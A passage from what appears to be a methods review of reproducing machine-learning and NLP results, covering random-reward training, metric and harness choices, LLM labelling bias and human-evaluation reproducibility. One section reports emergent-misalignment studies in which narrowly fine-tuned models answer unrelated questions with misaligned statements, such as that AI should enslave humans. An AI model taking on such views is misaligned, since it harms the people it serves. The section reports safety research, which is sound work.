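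The results at three billion parameters look better than the title suggests. Seven promising modifications finished training at that size, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their average gain rose from 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger, so perhaps these modifications help more in larger models. But there was only one baseline run at this size, and if it scored 0.7 points too low, all seven gains would be inflated by that amount. Two more baseline runs, at about three days each, would have made the gains much easier to interpret. When many variants share one baseline, an extra run of the baseline is more useful than an extra run of any variant.

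Not all of the failures count against the original claims. HyperConnections had worked in a model with 671 billion parameters, but the shared code supported only part of the published design. The test that failed used this simplified version in a model with three billion parameters, over 200 times smaller, and its training settings were not chosen for it.

The change of measure mattered for attention. Sigmoid attention would have looked nearly harmless from its loss alone, which was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy fell from 48% to 32%.

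### Training with random rewards

A training procedure is also a component, and its effect can depend on the model it starts from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised accuracy. Training with these random or incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

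Why would a coin toss teach anything? *Spurious Rewards* points to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. Let $r$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. GRPO limits how far one round of training can move it: once $r$ passes $1+\epsilon$, good rewards stop pushing it up, and once it falls below $1-\epsilon$, bad rewards stop pushing it down. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel between these limits. Outside them only one kind remains, so the average push is

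$$G(r)=\begin{cases}+\mu & r<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & 1-\epsilon\le r\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\mu & r>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

for some positive $\mu$. Take $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token that already had a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token never feels the downward push. It does feel the upward one if it drops below 0.68. A token at 0.5 can leave the band on either side. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to do. In Qwen2.5, according to Shao and colleagues, that includes reasoning in the form of Python code, which goes with better answers.

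Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with the same set-up and saw the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. They suspected that Qwen was already likely to recite answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark newer than both models, neither completed any.

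Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, its gains were small and unstable and faded on longer problems, while reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the original gains.

The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong. The second half of the conclusion goes too far, because the new experiment changed more than the contamination. Long sums with decimal answers are a different task from competition problems, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for sums. The correct reward also changed, from 1 or 0 to a score for how close the answer was. Fresh competition problems would have been a cleaner test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy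 rewards, reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release. That supports Wu and colleagues, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and they are harder.

Part of the gain may not need either explanation. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping a problem in the official chat format made the Qwen base model much less accurate, and that training mostly restored the accuracy it would have had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the related objection that this and similar papers report lower starting scores than official releases or standardised evaluations do. They argue that training that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a simple prompt can achieve without training. A rerun with the same prompt would repeat this flaw in the baseline.

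By late 2026 the contrast between model families had weakened. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the question with random tokens. The checkpoint's accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. So the effect is not limited to Qwen, and recitation of training problems can't explain it, because those problems were gibberish.

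*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It seems safe to say only that random rewards can bring out an ability a model already has, that the size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt, and that a gain on an old benchmark from one model family is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. The last point affects many other papers, because Qwen2.5 was a popular model for such experiments.

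### Smart contracts: the same experiment on five models

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, where nobody can patch them after release. Chen and colleagues used GPT models to look for nine kinds of vulnerability in them. GPT-4 found most of the real ones but raised many false alarms. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, published in 2026, repeats the experiment on the same 142 contracts with the same prompts. Each model ran five times on every contract, and a second prompt turned each written report into a 0 or 1 for each kind of vulnerability.

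In the table, recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the model reported, and specificity is the share of contracts without a given vulnerability that the model cleared of it. Both are averages over the nine kinds of vulnerability. Youden's $J$ is recall plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores about 0.

| Model | Architecture, as the study labels it | Recall | Specificity | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
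| GPT-4, original study | dense Transformer | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, rerun | dense Transformer | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3 12B | dense Transformer | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-3.5 35B | mixture of experts | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | mixture of experts | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| RWKV-7 13B | recurrent network | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A dense Transformer uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture of experts uses only some. A recurrent network has no attention and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state.

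The rerun closely matched the original averages, but some individual results differed. GPT-4's specificity on unchecked calls, one kind of vulnerability, was 0.68 in the original and 0.42 in the rerun. That gap is large for the same model version and prompt, and it is a reason not to read much into single categories. The drop in recall from 0.90 to about 0.30 for DeepSeek and RWKV-7 is far too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

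Chen and colleagues found high recall, meaning few missed vulnerabilities, and low precision, meaning only a small share of alarms were real. Low precision held for every model, at 0.15 to 0.24. High recall held for GPT-4 and Gemma-3, mostly held for Qwen-3.5, and did not hold for the other two models, so it does not hold for LLMs in general.

*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* acknowledges at the start that its design can't isolate architecture as the reason some models miss vulnerabilities, because the models also differ in size, training data, tokenizer, fine-tuning and cut-off date. Its discussion nevertheless calls RWKV-7 a "structural control" that isolates the contribution of attention, and suggests that attention may be necessary for such tasks. One recurrent model from different developers, trained on different data, can't establish either claim.

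The table is evidence against the explanation, because the two mixtures of experts differ more from each other than Qwen-3.5 does from GPT-4. The label for GPT-4 is also a guess. OpenAI's technical report describes it as a Transformer-style model without further details of its architecture or size, so it may well be a mixture of experts too.

Conversion errors may also have affected the scores. The models had to turn their own free-form reports into zeros and ones, and the study didn't check how well each of them did this. (Chen and colleagues had checked 50 of GPT's conversions and found three faulty.) If a weaker model leaves a vulnerability out of its final list, the score probably treats it as not found. This lowers recall and raises specificity, which is the pattern DeepSeek and RWKV-7 show. Having one model convert all the reports would be an easy way to test this. Two other models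 got stuck repeating themselves and produced nothing to score.

To test architecture properly, a researcher would train the networks on the same data with the same budget, as Narang and colleagues did. If that is too expensive, the next best option is to test several models from each family and compare the differences between families with the differences within them.

### Forty-one models in place of one

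Trying many models also helps when the original one is no longer available. In 2023 Trott and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 keeps track of what a character in a story knows. John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The researchers compared how likely the model was to continue "John thinks the book is in the" with "box" or with "basket". The model's predictions depended on what John had seen, but less than people's responses did. GPT-3 was the only model in the study, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it.

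Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, reused the 192 passages and the answers of 613 people, and tested 41 models with downloadable weights. After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 were sensitive to John's knowledge. The best model got 74.5% right, about the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%. Guessing gives 50%, and people got 82.7%. For all 41 models, what John had seen still helped predict people's answers after the analysis accounted for each model's probabilities.

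Here too, the conclusion depends on how the claim is worded. The claim that a system trained mainly on text can become sensitive to what others believe needs only one example, and now has at least 14. The broader claim that language models are sensitive to what others believe looks doubtful. The other 27 models don't disprove it, though, because the passages come from only 12 scenarios, and a test with so few can miss a modest effect. The claim that learning from text doesn't fully account for human performance held for all 41 models.

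The 41 models are less varied than their number suggests. They come from five families, and many are versions of each other in different sizes or with and without instruction tuning. They were also fairly small, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the strongest commercial models, since nobody outside the companies knows what went into them, but the gap between people and models may not hold for larger ones.

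Testing 41 models also made it possible to look for patterns that one model can't show. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in". GPT-3 showed the same tendency in the original study, which did not follow it up in people. The human effect falls in the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could explain it, but not the effect of what John saw.

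### Reusing a measurement from another model

Researchers sometimes want to apply detailed measurements from one model to the next, as well as the overall finding. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested whether this works for persona prompts, which ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026). An effect here is the shift in the model's preference between two answers when one attribute of the person changes, for example from cautious to risk-seeking.

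Zhou and colleagues studied seven pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a version with further training. Such training usually strengthens persona effects, but unevenly. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. To describe these changes, they fitted a multiplier for each combination on 181 questions, then used the multipliers to predict the answers to 45 new ones. For OLMo-3, the predictions were 3.1 points better than those from a single multiplier for all combinations, where a point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects.

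Zhou and colleagues then used one pair's multipliers to predict another pair's effects, in all 42 directions. Even after rescaling to fit the new model, the borrowed multipliers did worse than a single multiplier in 40 directions, significantly in 29. A more flexible adjustment, with two fitted numbers, removed the losses, but no direction showed a significant gain, and the median gain was 0.03 points. They call such effects "predictable without being portable".

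The single multiplier makes this a good design. Without it, the adjusted multipliers would still have improved on the unadjusted ones, and the improvement could have been mistaken for a benefit of the borrowed pattern when it came entirely from the adjustment. The same mistake is possible whenever someone tunes an old method on a new model, so the fair control is a simple method that gets the same tuning data. However, only OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 had clearly uneven effects under the strictest test. The other five pairs had less to borrow or to predict, so a failure to transfer there is weak evidence about whether the pattern carries over.

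### Emergent misalignment in smaller models

One finding about AI safety has survived changes of both model and training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, many of whose answers were incoherent. It was therefore unclear whether the finding depended on GPT-4o or on code.

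Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the insecure code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Models fine-tuned on this advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 6% and 67% for the open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appeared with different ways of fine-tuning, including one that adds very few new weights.

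Each time, harmful training in a narrow area affected answers to unrelated questions, and the new results show that the training data need not be code. The rate was higher than the original 20%, but this is not a failed reproduction, since the models and training data were different and nobody claimed that the rate was constant. Turner and colleagues chose datasets that would produce the effect clearly, so that others could study it. Their results are therefore good evidence that the effect is general, but not of how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it. They also kept the original eight questions and the same kind of scoring by an LLM judge, so a weakness in either would affect both studies.

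## Changing the evaluation: metrics, prompts and raters

Turner and colleagues changed the models and the training data but kept the scoring. A study can instead change only the evaluation: the metric, the prompt, the rule for reading answers, or the people who judge them. If the result changes, it depended on how the researchers evaluated the system.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer the GSM8K test problems once, saved the responses, and applied three simple rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%, and a looser rule that searched for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.6%. Because all three rules were applied to the same responses, the choice of rule accounts for the whole gap of 36 points.

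### Metrics for translation

BERTScore, MoverScore and BaryScore rate a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. Each uses BERT to turn the words of both texts into vectors. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, MoverScore finds the least total distance needed to move one set of vectors onto the other, and BaryScore compares the two sets as probability distributions. Researchers judge these metrics by how closely their scores correlate with human ratings of the same translations.

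The MoverScore and BaryScore papers each claimed an improvement over the older metrics. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) first repeated the experiments with the published code. Their results were mostly close to the scores that designers had reported for their own metrics. BERTScore's average correlation was 0.354, against 0.353 in the original paper, and MoverScore's results matched exactly on five of seven language pairs. MoverScore's designers explained privately that they had changed the preprocessing for the other two pairs, which neither the paper nor the code mentions.

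The claims of superiority did worse. The BaryScore paper reported a lead of 0.069 over MoverScore on the 2015 data from WMT, an annual translation competition, when both metrics used a fine-tuned version of BERT. In the rerun the lead was 0.004, mainly because MoverScore's correlation rose from 0.704 to 0.760. Chen and colleagues then ran all three metrics with the same ordinary BERT model on four years of WMT data:

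| Data | BERTScore | MoverScore | BaryScore | Metric whose designers used these data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2015 | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.748 | BaryScore |
| WMT 2016 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.694 | BaryScore |
| WMT 2017 | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.709 | MoverScore |
| WMT 2018 | 0.354 | 0.350 | 0.339 | BERTScore |

The 2018 figures are lower because they use Kendall's $\tau$ instead of Pearson's $r$. Every metric comes first, or ties for first, on the data its own designers chose. The gaps are at most 0.015, which chance could easily produce, but it is a little suspicious that they all favour the designers' own metric. Switching to the fine-tuned BERT raised MoverScore's correlation by 0.02 to 0.035, so the choice of BERT model matters more than the matching methods the papers focus on.

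SentSim, the fourth metric in the study, compares a translation directly with the source text. Chen and colleagues reproduced its scores exactly, then noticed that the script read the wrong column of the data file and had correlated SentSim with the translation system's confidence instead of the human ratings. With the right column, the correlation for English–German fell from 0.48 to 0.06 and the average from 0.498 to 0.454. That put SentSim below two baselines it had seemed to beat.

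Chen and colleagues then deliberately varied the preprocessing, mostly for MoverScore. The table gives the size of each effect relative to the correlation with human ratings.

| Change | Usual effect | A case with a much larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing common words such as "the", with three different lists or not at all | 2–4% | over 10% (Russian, 2017) |
| No longer giving rare words more weight | under 5% | over 35% (German–English, 2019) |
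| Calculating those weights from other texts | under 1% | 0.22 fell to 0.17 (German–English, 2019) |
| Treating the pieces into which BERT splits rare words differently | under 2% | over 4% (Turkish and Russian) |
| Keeping punctuation | under 1% | over 3% (English–Turkish) |

At a correlation of 0.7, a spread of 2–4% is a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.028. That is about as large as the biggest gap between the three metrics, or larger, so a different list of common words to remove could change their ranking. The comparison is slightly unfair to MoverScore, because its original translation setup kept common words, and removing them mostly made the metric worse. The evidence on languages is more damaging. MoverScore's default handling of punctuation and word pieces was the best choice for English, but for the other languages it was best in only 2 of 16 cases. The original results covered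 only English, so they give little reason to expect the same quality in Turkish.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Benchmarks for language models leave even more choices to the researcher, including the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of the answer and how a program reads that answer. Another of Verma's experiments varied only the length limit. Qwen3-8B solved 51.6% of the GSM8K problems with at most 256 tokens and 93.2% with at most 1,024. The lower limit cut off 59% of the responses, and the higher one cut off 0.2%. Reporting the share of cut-off responses is easy and would reveal this problem.

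A study that replaces a benchmark's prompts often replaces its scoring too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, separates the two changes with four scores. Let $S^{x,y}$ be a model's score with prompts and settings $x$ (original $o$ or standardised $s$) and scoring rule $y$ (original $o$, a fixed text pattern $r$, or an LLM judge $j$). Then

$$S^{s,j}-S^{o,o}=(S^{s,j}-S^{s,r})+(S^{s,r}-S^{o,r})+(S^{o,r}-S^{o,o}).$$

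The middle bracket is the effect of the new prompts and settings, because the same rule scores both sets of responses. The other two brackets compare scoring rules on identical text. The split depends on the route, since the text pattern may suit one set of responses better than the other.

Reasonable choices about how to run an evaluation can change which model ranks first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups. In 24 of them, which combined four answer formats with six orders of the options, the models wrote their answers. In the other two, a program picked the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. The best model in the standard set-up, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the set-up. Four different models came first in at least one set-up, and eight reached the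 top three.

Parupudi's detailed results support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, "Choosing a harness is choosing a winner" (a harness is the software and settings that run a benchmark). Two models took first place in 24 of the 26 set-ups, with median leads of 182 and 99 questions. The other two won once each, by one question and by three. One of them, mixtral-8x7b, never scored above 66%, so it can only have come first where the strongest models did far worse than usual.

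Parupudi also reports that, on average, 85% of the answers a model gets right in the standard set-up become wrong in at least one other. This figure depends heavily on the worst set-up. If gemma4-31b scores 31% in one set-up, it can't be right in all 26 on more than 31% of the questions. The scoring method mattered most. With everything else at the standard setting, models stayed right on 31% of the questions across all the scoring methods Parupudi used, 40% across all formats and 60% across all orders. But rating the probability of an option's text is arguably a different task from choosing a letter, so a drop there is weak evidence about the original claim.

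Other studies find much smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several versions of its prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Ranks changed substantially only in the middle of the table, where scores were close. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the program that extracts answers found none in 98% of the Korean responses of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, compared with 13% of its English ones. A better program brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, but the rankings by category hardly changed (Spearman's $\rho$ = 0.99).

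Prompt wording and layout seem to do the most harm when they stop the scoring program from reading the answer, and this can affect one model much more than another. *AuditKIT* (2026) gives a small example in which three models labelled 100 movie-review sentences. The lowest-scoring model caught up with the others once a program extracted the label from its longer replies, and the sample was then too small to rank the three. It therefore helps to count each model's unreadable answers, and to read a few dozen of them, before interpreting any change in ranking.

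The prompts given to competing models also matter, just as MoverScore's settings did in the BaryScore paper. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. For the larger models, changing the competitors' prompts moved the ranks far more than choosing the best prompt for one model while its competitors kept their reported scores. A fair test therefore runs all the models on the same number of prompts and reports the average and the spread.

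### When the measuring tool reverses the finding

Social scientists use language models as measuring instruments, for instance to label thousands of texts before a statistical analysis. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) tested whether the results depend on who or what supplies the labels, keeping the texts and the regression fixed. They report the test in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, a chapter of a book due out in 2027.

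One dataset contains tweets by American legislators, each labelled civil or uncivil, and is used to test whether Republicans' tweets are more uncivil than Democrats' after controlling for chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative. With labels from language models, it was positive for all ten combinations of model and prompting style, and statistically significant for eight of them. If the human labels are right, a researcher who had tried all ten would have been very confident of the wrong sign.

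The reason is simple algebra. Let $y$ be the human label (1 for uncivil, 0 for civil) and $\hat y$ the model's. Linear regression is additive in the outcome, so for the same tweets and the same predictors

$$\hat\beta(\hat y)=\hat\beta(y)+\hat\beta(\hat y-y).$$

The last term is the coefficient from a regression of the model's errors on party. It is zero if the errors are unrelated to party, however many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans call 20% of Republican and 25% of Democratic tweets uncivil. If a model's errors raise the Republican share by 15 points and the Democratic share by 5, the shares become 35% and 30%, and the Republican share minus the Democratic share goes from −5 to +5 points. Accuracy can't reveal this because it doesn't show which party's tweets the model mislabels.

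Agreement between the models was not a safeguard either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. For a pair of models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera divided the number of tweets that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. Among the five best set-ups, this share averaged 0.52, compared with about 0.13 if their errors were unrelated. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned on the human labels, overlapped much less with the others (0.24), and its coefficient was close to the one from the human labels. Some of that success comes from training on the same coders' idea of incivility.

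The sign of the effect reversed in only one of the three datasets. For news articles about political threats and for campaign advertisements, the models mostly overstated or understated the effect. The chapter also treats the human coders' labels as correct, but incivility is partly a matter of opinion, so the coders could have been the biased ones. Still, the result shows that the finding about party depends on who or what labels the data, which a paper that used only one model would not have revealed.

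The chapter recommends an existing correction called design-based supervised learning. A researcher hand-labels a random part of the texts and uses these labels to remove the error term. On the tweets, this brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human one, but made the estimates less precise. With 10% of the tweets hand-labelled, the corrected 95% interval was 0.30 wide for the best model and 0.46 for the worst. The hand-labelled tweets alone gave an interval 0.25 wide. A combination of three open models roughly matched that, so here the language models added almost nothing to the hand-labelling.

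### New raters in a new laboratory

Even the closest repeat of a human evaluation usually uses new raters, so at least one condition changes. ReproHum, a project with partner laboratories in several countries, tried to find out how much this affects the results and which kinds of evaluation can still be reproduced. The *ReproHum* page of one partner, CiTIUS, describes two aims, to develop a method for testing the reproducibility of human evaluations and a way to run such tests in several laboratories. Most of the results appeared in ReproNLP, a yearly shared task. In its main track, the organisers supplied the materials for an experiment and usually assigned two laboratories to repeat it without contact with each other or the original authors. To save money, each repeat covered one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset.

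The project first aimed for exact repetition, but few papers allowed it. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) found that only 13% of the papers it considered had low enough barriers to reproduction. Reporting has not improved much since. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 recent papers with human evaluations of longer texts for 20 details, such as payment, instructions and rater recruitment. The median paper reported seven. About half included the instructions, and 65% did not name the recruitment platform. Any mention of a detail counted, so the true gaps are larger.

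For the 2023 round, the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail. By 2024 they had given this up. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, explain that it was "ultimately infeasible" and argue that a good evaluation should be robust to minor differences. When a detail was missing, the laboratories now drafted a solution, the project team approved it, and both laboratories used it.

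This seems right for anyone who wants to use the finding, because a ranking of systems that depends on an unreported detail of the rating form is of little use. But the new rule makes the two repeats more like each other than like the original, so when both depart from the original in the same direction, the shared solution could be the cause. A 2024 experiment seems to fit this pattern. Raters compared the fluency of a text generator with four rivals, and the two repeats correlated with each other at 0.75, but with the original at only −0.36 and 0.07. Either the original was unusual, or something the repeats had in common made their results differ from it.

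### Which evaluations held up

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) tabulates results from 2023 to 2025 for 26 evaluations, each repeated once or twice, with the average CV* for each (lower is better). Belz and colleagues see four patterns. Evaluations with more raters tend to have a lower CV*, as do those with few answer options. Asking raters to compare outputs gives a lower CV* on average than asking them to rate each output directly (16.4 against 23.1). The two highest CV* values came from evaluations that asked raters to count things.

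Medians, which a few extreme results affect less, give a slightly different picture:

| Design | Evaluations | Median CV* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 14 | 13 |
| Fewer than seven | 12 | 28 |
| Three answer options or fewer | 17 | 16 |
| More than three | 9 | 27 |
| Comparing outputs | 11 | 20 |
| Rating outputs directly | 10 | 18 |
| Counting errors or facts | 3 | 85 |

The number of raters shows the clearest pattern. All but one of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters had a CV* below 23. Yet one paper with only three raters per experiment produced values of 3, 7 and 10, among the best in the table. Comparisons lose their advantage over direct rating when medians are used, because two very poor results (56 and 59) had raised the mean for direct rating. Seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* under 11 offered three or fewer answer options, but so did 17 of all 26, which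 makes this pattern much less striking.

CV* itself probably explains some of the poor results for counting. In one experiment, more than 130 people per round counted how many facts in a basketball report were supported by the game statistics and how many were contradicted. The CV* was 12 for supported facts and 85 for contradicted ones, though the task and number of people were the same. Contradictions are presumably rarer, and the same disagreement gives a much higher CV* for a rarer outcome, as with error rates compared with accuracy. The highest CV*, 150, was also for errors (redundant statements), counted by two people.

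Comparisons also have a built-in advantage over direct ratings on CV*. When a new group of raters is harsher, direct ratings fall for every system and CV* rises. This happened in the earlier readability example, even though all three rankings stayed the same. In a comparison, one system has to win each time, so the scores can't all fall together and harshness doesn't raise CV*. Whether this counts as better reproducibility depends on whether the absolute level of the scores matters.

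These patterns don't show what causes good agreement. With 26 evaluations from fewer than 20 papers, two or three unusual ones can change the patterns, and values based on one repeat aren't strictly comparable with values based on two. The properties are also correlated. Large groups of raters usually come from crowdsourcing sites, where researchers tend to ask simple questions with few options, while evaluations with two raters include some of the hardest tasks, such as checking whether definitions of scientific terms contain errors. Isolating the effect of the answer format would require randomly assigning raters to one format or the other for the same texts, which ReproNLP did not do.

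Two experiments on how well systems preserve meaning differed widely in how closely repeats matched the original results. Hosking and Lapata asked crowd workers which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Two laboratories repeated this with 120 people each. All six pairwise rankings of the four systems held both times, and the CV* was 4. Reif and colleagues asked six people to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. In the one repeat so far, only 6 of 15 pairwise rankings held, and the CV* was 30. The system that scored highest in the original came last.

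The slider may be partly to blame, but five of the six systems in the original study scored within 5 points of each other, so most of the 15 pairwise rankings were close to chance even then. The sixth system was clearly the worst, and four of its five rankings held, compared with two of the ten rankings among the other systems. Hosking and Lapata's systems were further apart, and each repeat had twenty times as many raters. Because the studies differ in so many ways, we can learn more from the comparison about which findings to expect to hold (those with clear gaps and many raters) than about sliders.

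### Language models as a tie-breaker

When two repeats of one evaluation contradict each other, a third group of raters could decide between them, but that costs money. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, suggest asking language models instead. In one of their cases, raters scored the informativeness of meeting summaries from six systems and a human-written summary. One repeat correlated with the original at 0.99 and the other at 0.01. Nine groups of four language models, given the same instructions, correlated with the original at 0.89 to 0.97. Their correlations with the repeat that disagreed with the original were all close to zero.

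The pattern held in their two other cases, and Huidrom and Belz conclude that language models can serve as a check, provided that at least two comparable human evaluations strongly disagree and several different groups of models strongly agree with each other and with one side only. They add that a correlation of zero with everything suggests that somebody matched scores to the wrong texts, and that a consistently negative correlation suggests that a bug reversed the sign.

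The correlations for the meeting summaries are strong largely because the original raters and the models all scored the human-written summary far above the others. Across the six systems alone, the published scores give correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 between the models and the original. That still favours the original, but it is much weaker support for its ranking of the systems. The human-written summary came third out of seven in the odd repeat, which is a strange result for systems from 2021 and would be a reason to check that repeat's data even without a language model.

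ReproNLP adopted the idea in 2025 with a fixed procedure:

1. Use as many different models as there were human raters per text.
2. Give them the original instructions with minimal changes, and describe the rating scale in words.
3. Extract the answers with a pattern stated in the prompt. If some don't fit, design further patterns from a random 10% of each model's outputs, and fill in any answers still missing at random.
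4. Combine the results in the same way as the original study.

The random answers in step 3 pull the systems' scores towards each other, so it would be better to leave those answers out and report how many there were.

In the clearest test, by August and colleagues, two people judged whether machine-written definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors. The figures are the percentages of definitions in which both raters, or at least one, found an error.

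| System | Both: original | Both: repeat | Both: models | At least one: original | At least one: repeat | At least one: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 25 | 38 | 78 | 68 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 35 | 52 | 78 | 75 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 85 | 86 | 78 | 98 |

The models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original raters, and the repeat did not. Belz and colleagues infer that the original is probably closer to the truth, which is reasonable for the ranking but less clear for the error rates. When one rater's objection is enough to count an error, the models' error rates are much closer to the repeat's (CV* of 13) than to the original's (CV* of 35). The models' results therefore support the original ranking but cast doubt on the original error rates. The evidence for the ranking is also weaker than in the earlier study because it comes from only one group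 of models, and a match over three systems is weak evidence anyway.

The check settled one of the other two contradictions that year, a case that involved only two systems. It didn't help with Reif and colleagues' slider experiment, where the models matched the original on 10 of 15 rankings and the repeat on 9.

The main objection is that the models may share a bias with the original raters. If both prefer fluent or confident definitions, for example, they will agree whether or not the definitions are correct. Suppose the original and the repeat seem equally likely to be right, and the models agree with the correct one 90% of the time. If they agree with the original, it has a 90% chance of being right. But if a shared bias makes them agree with the original half the time even when it is wrong, that chance falls to $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 64%. Adding models doesn't help if they all have the same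 bias, and the overlapping errors on the tweets in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study suggest that they often do. Huidrom and Belz's twelve groups also used only eight models between them.

The evidence on how language models compare with human raters is mixed. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), Huidrom and Belz report that models given instructions written for humans correlate better with human evaluations than human judges do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the opposite for summaries of computer code. GPT-4-turbo agreed with individual raters significantly less than the raters agreed with each other, even on the items where the humans agreed most. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared language models with human raters on over 70,000 items, found that agreement varied a great deal between tasks, and advises validating the models on each new task. Huidrom and Belz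 present agreement with one human evaluation as a built-in reliability check that makes separate validation unnecessary. That seems too optimistic, because a shared bias would also produce such agreement.

Using the tie-breaker only to decide where to look for mistakes avoids most of these problems. If the models' ratings clearly agree with one repeat, the sensible next step is to check the other for a mistake in the data or the scoring. A mistake found there is much better evidence than the models' ratings. If there is none, only more human raters can resolve the disagreement, ideally people who differ from the original raters in whatever way might have biased them.

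## Explaining a disagreement

A mistake in one of the experiments is only one possible reason for a disagreement between them. When a result disappears after a deliberate change, there are four main explanations:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | Run that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The original result was lucky, or the best of several | The effect is already weaker before any change | Same-conditions rerun with new seeds, and with new test items if the original team tuned on the old ones |
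| The claim holds only in a narrower scope | The rerun matches the original, and undoing one particular change restores the effect | Undo that change, then vary the condition in steps |
| The reproduction contains an error | The result depends on whose code runs, even under the same conditions | A second implementation, or the original code on the new data |
| The two experiments measure different things | The two measures disagree about the same outputs | Score one set of outputs both ways |

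The original may also contain an error, and rerunning its code will repeat it, as happened with the essay grader's wrongly averaged F1.

### A disagreement with several causes

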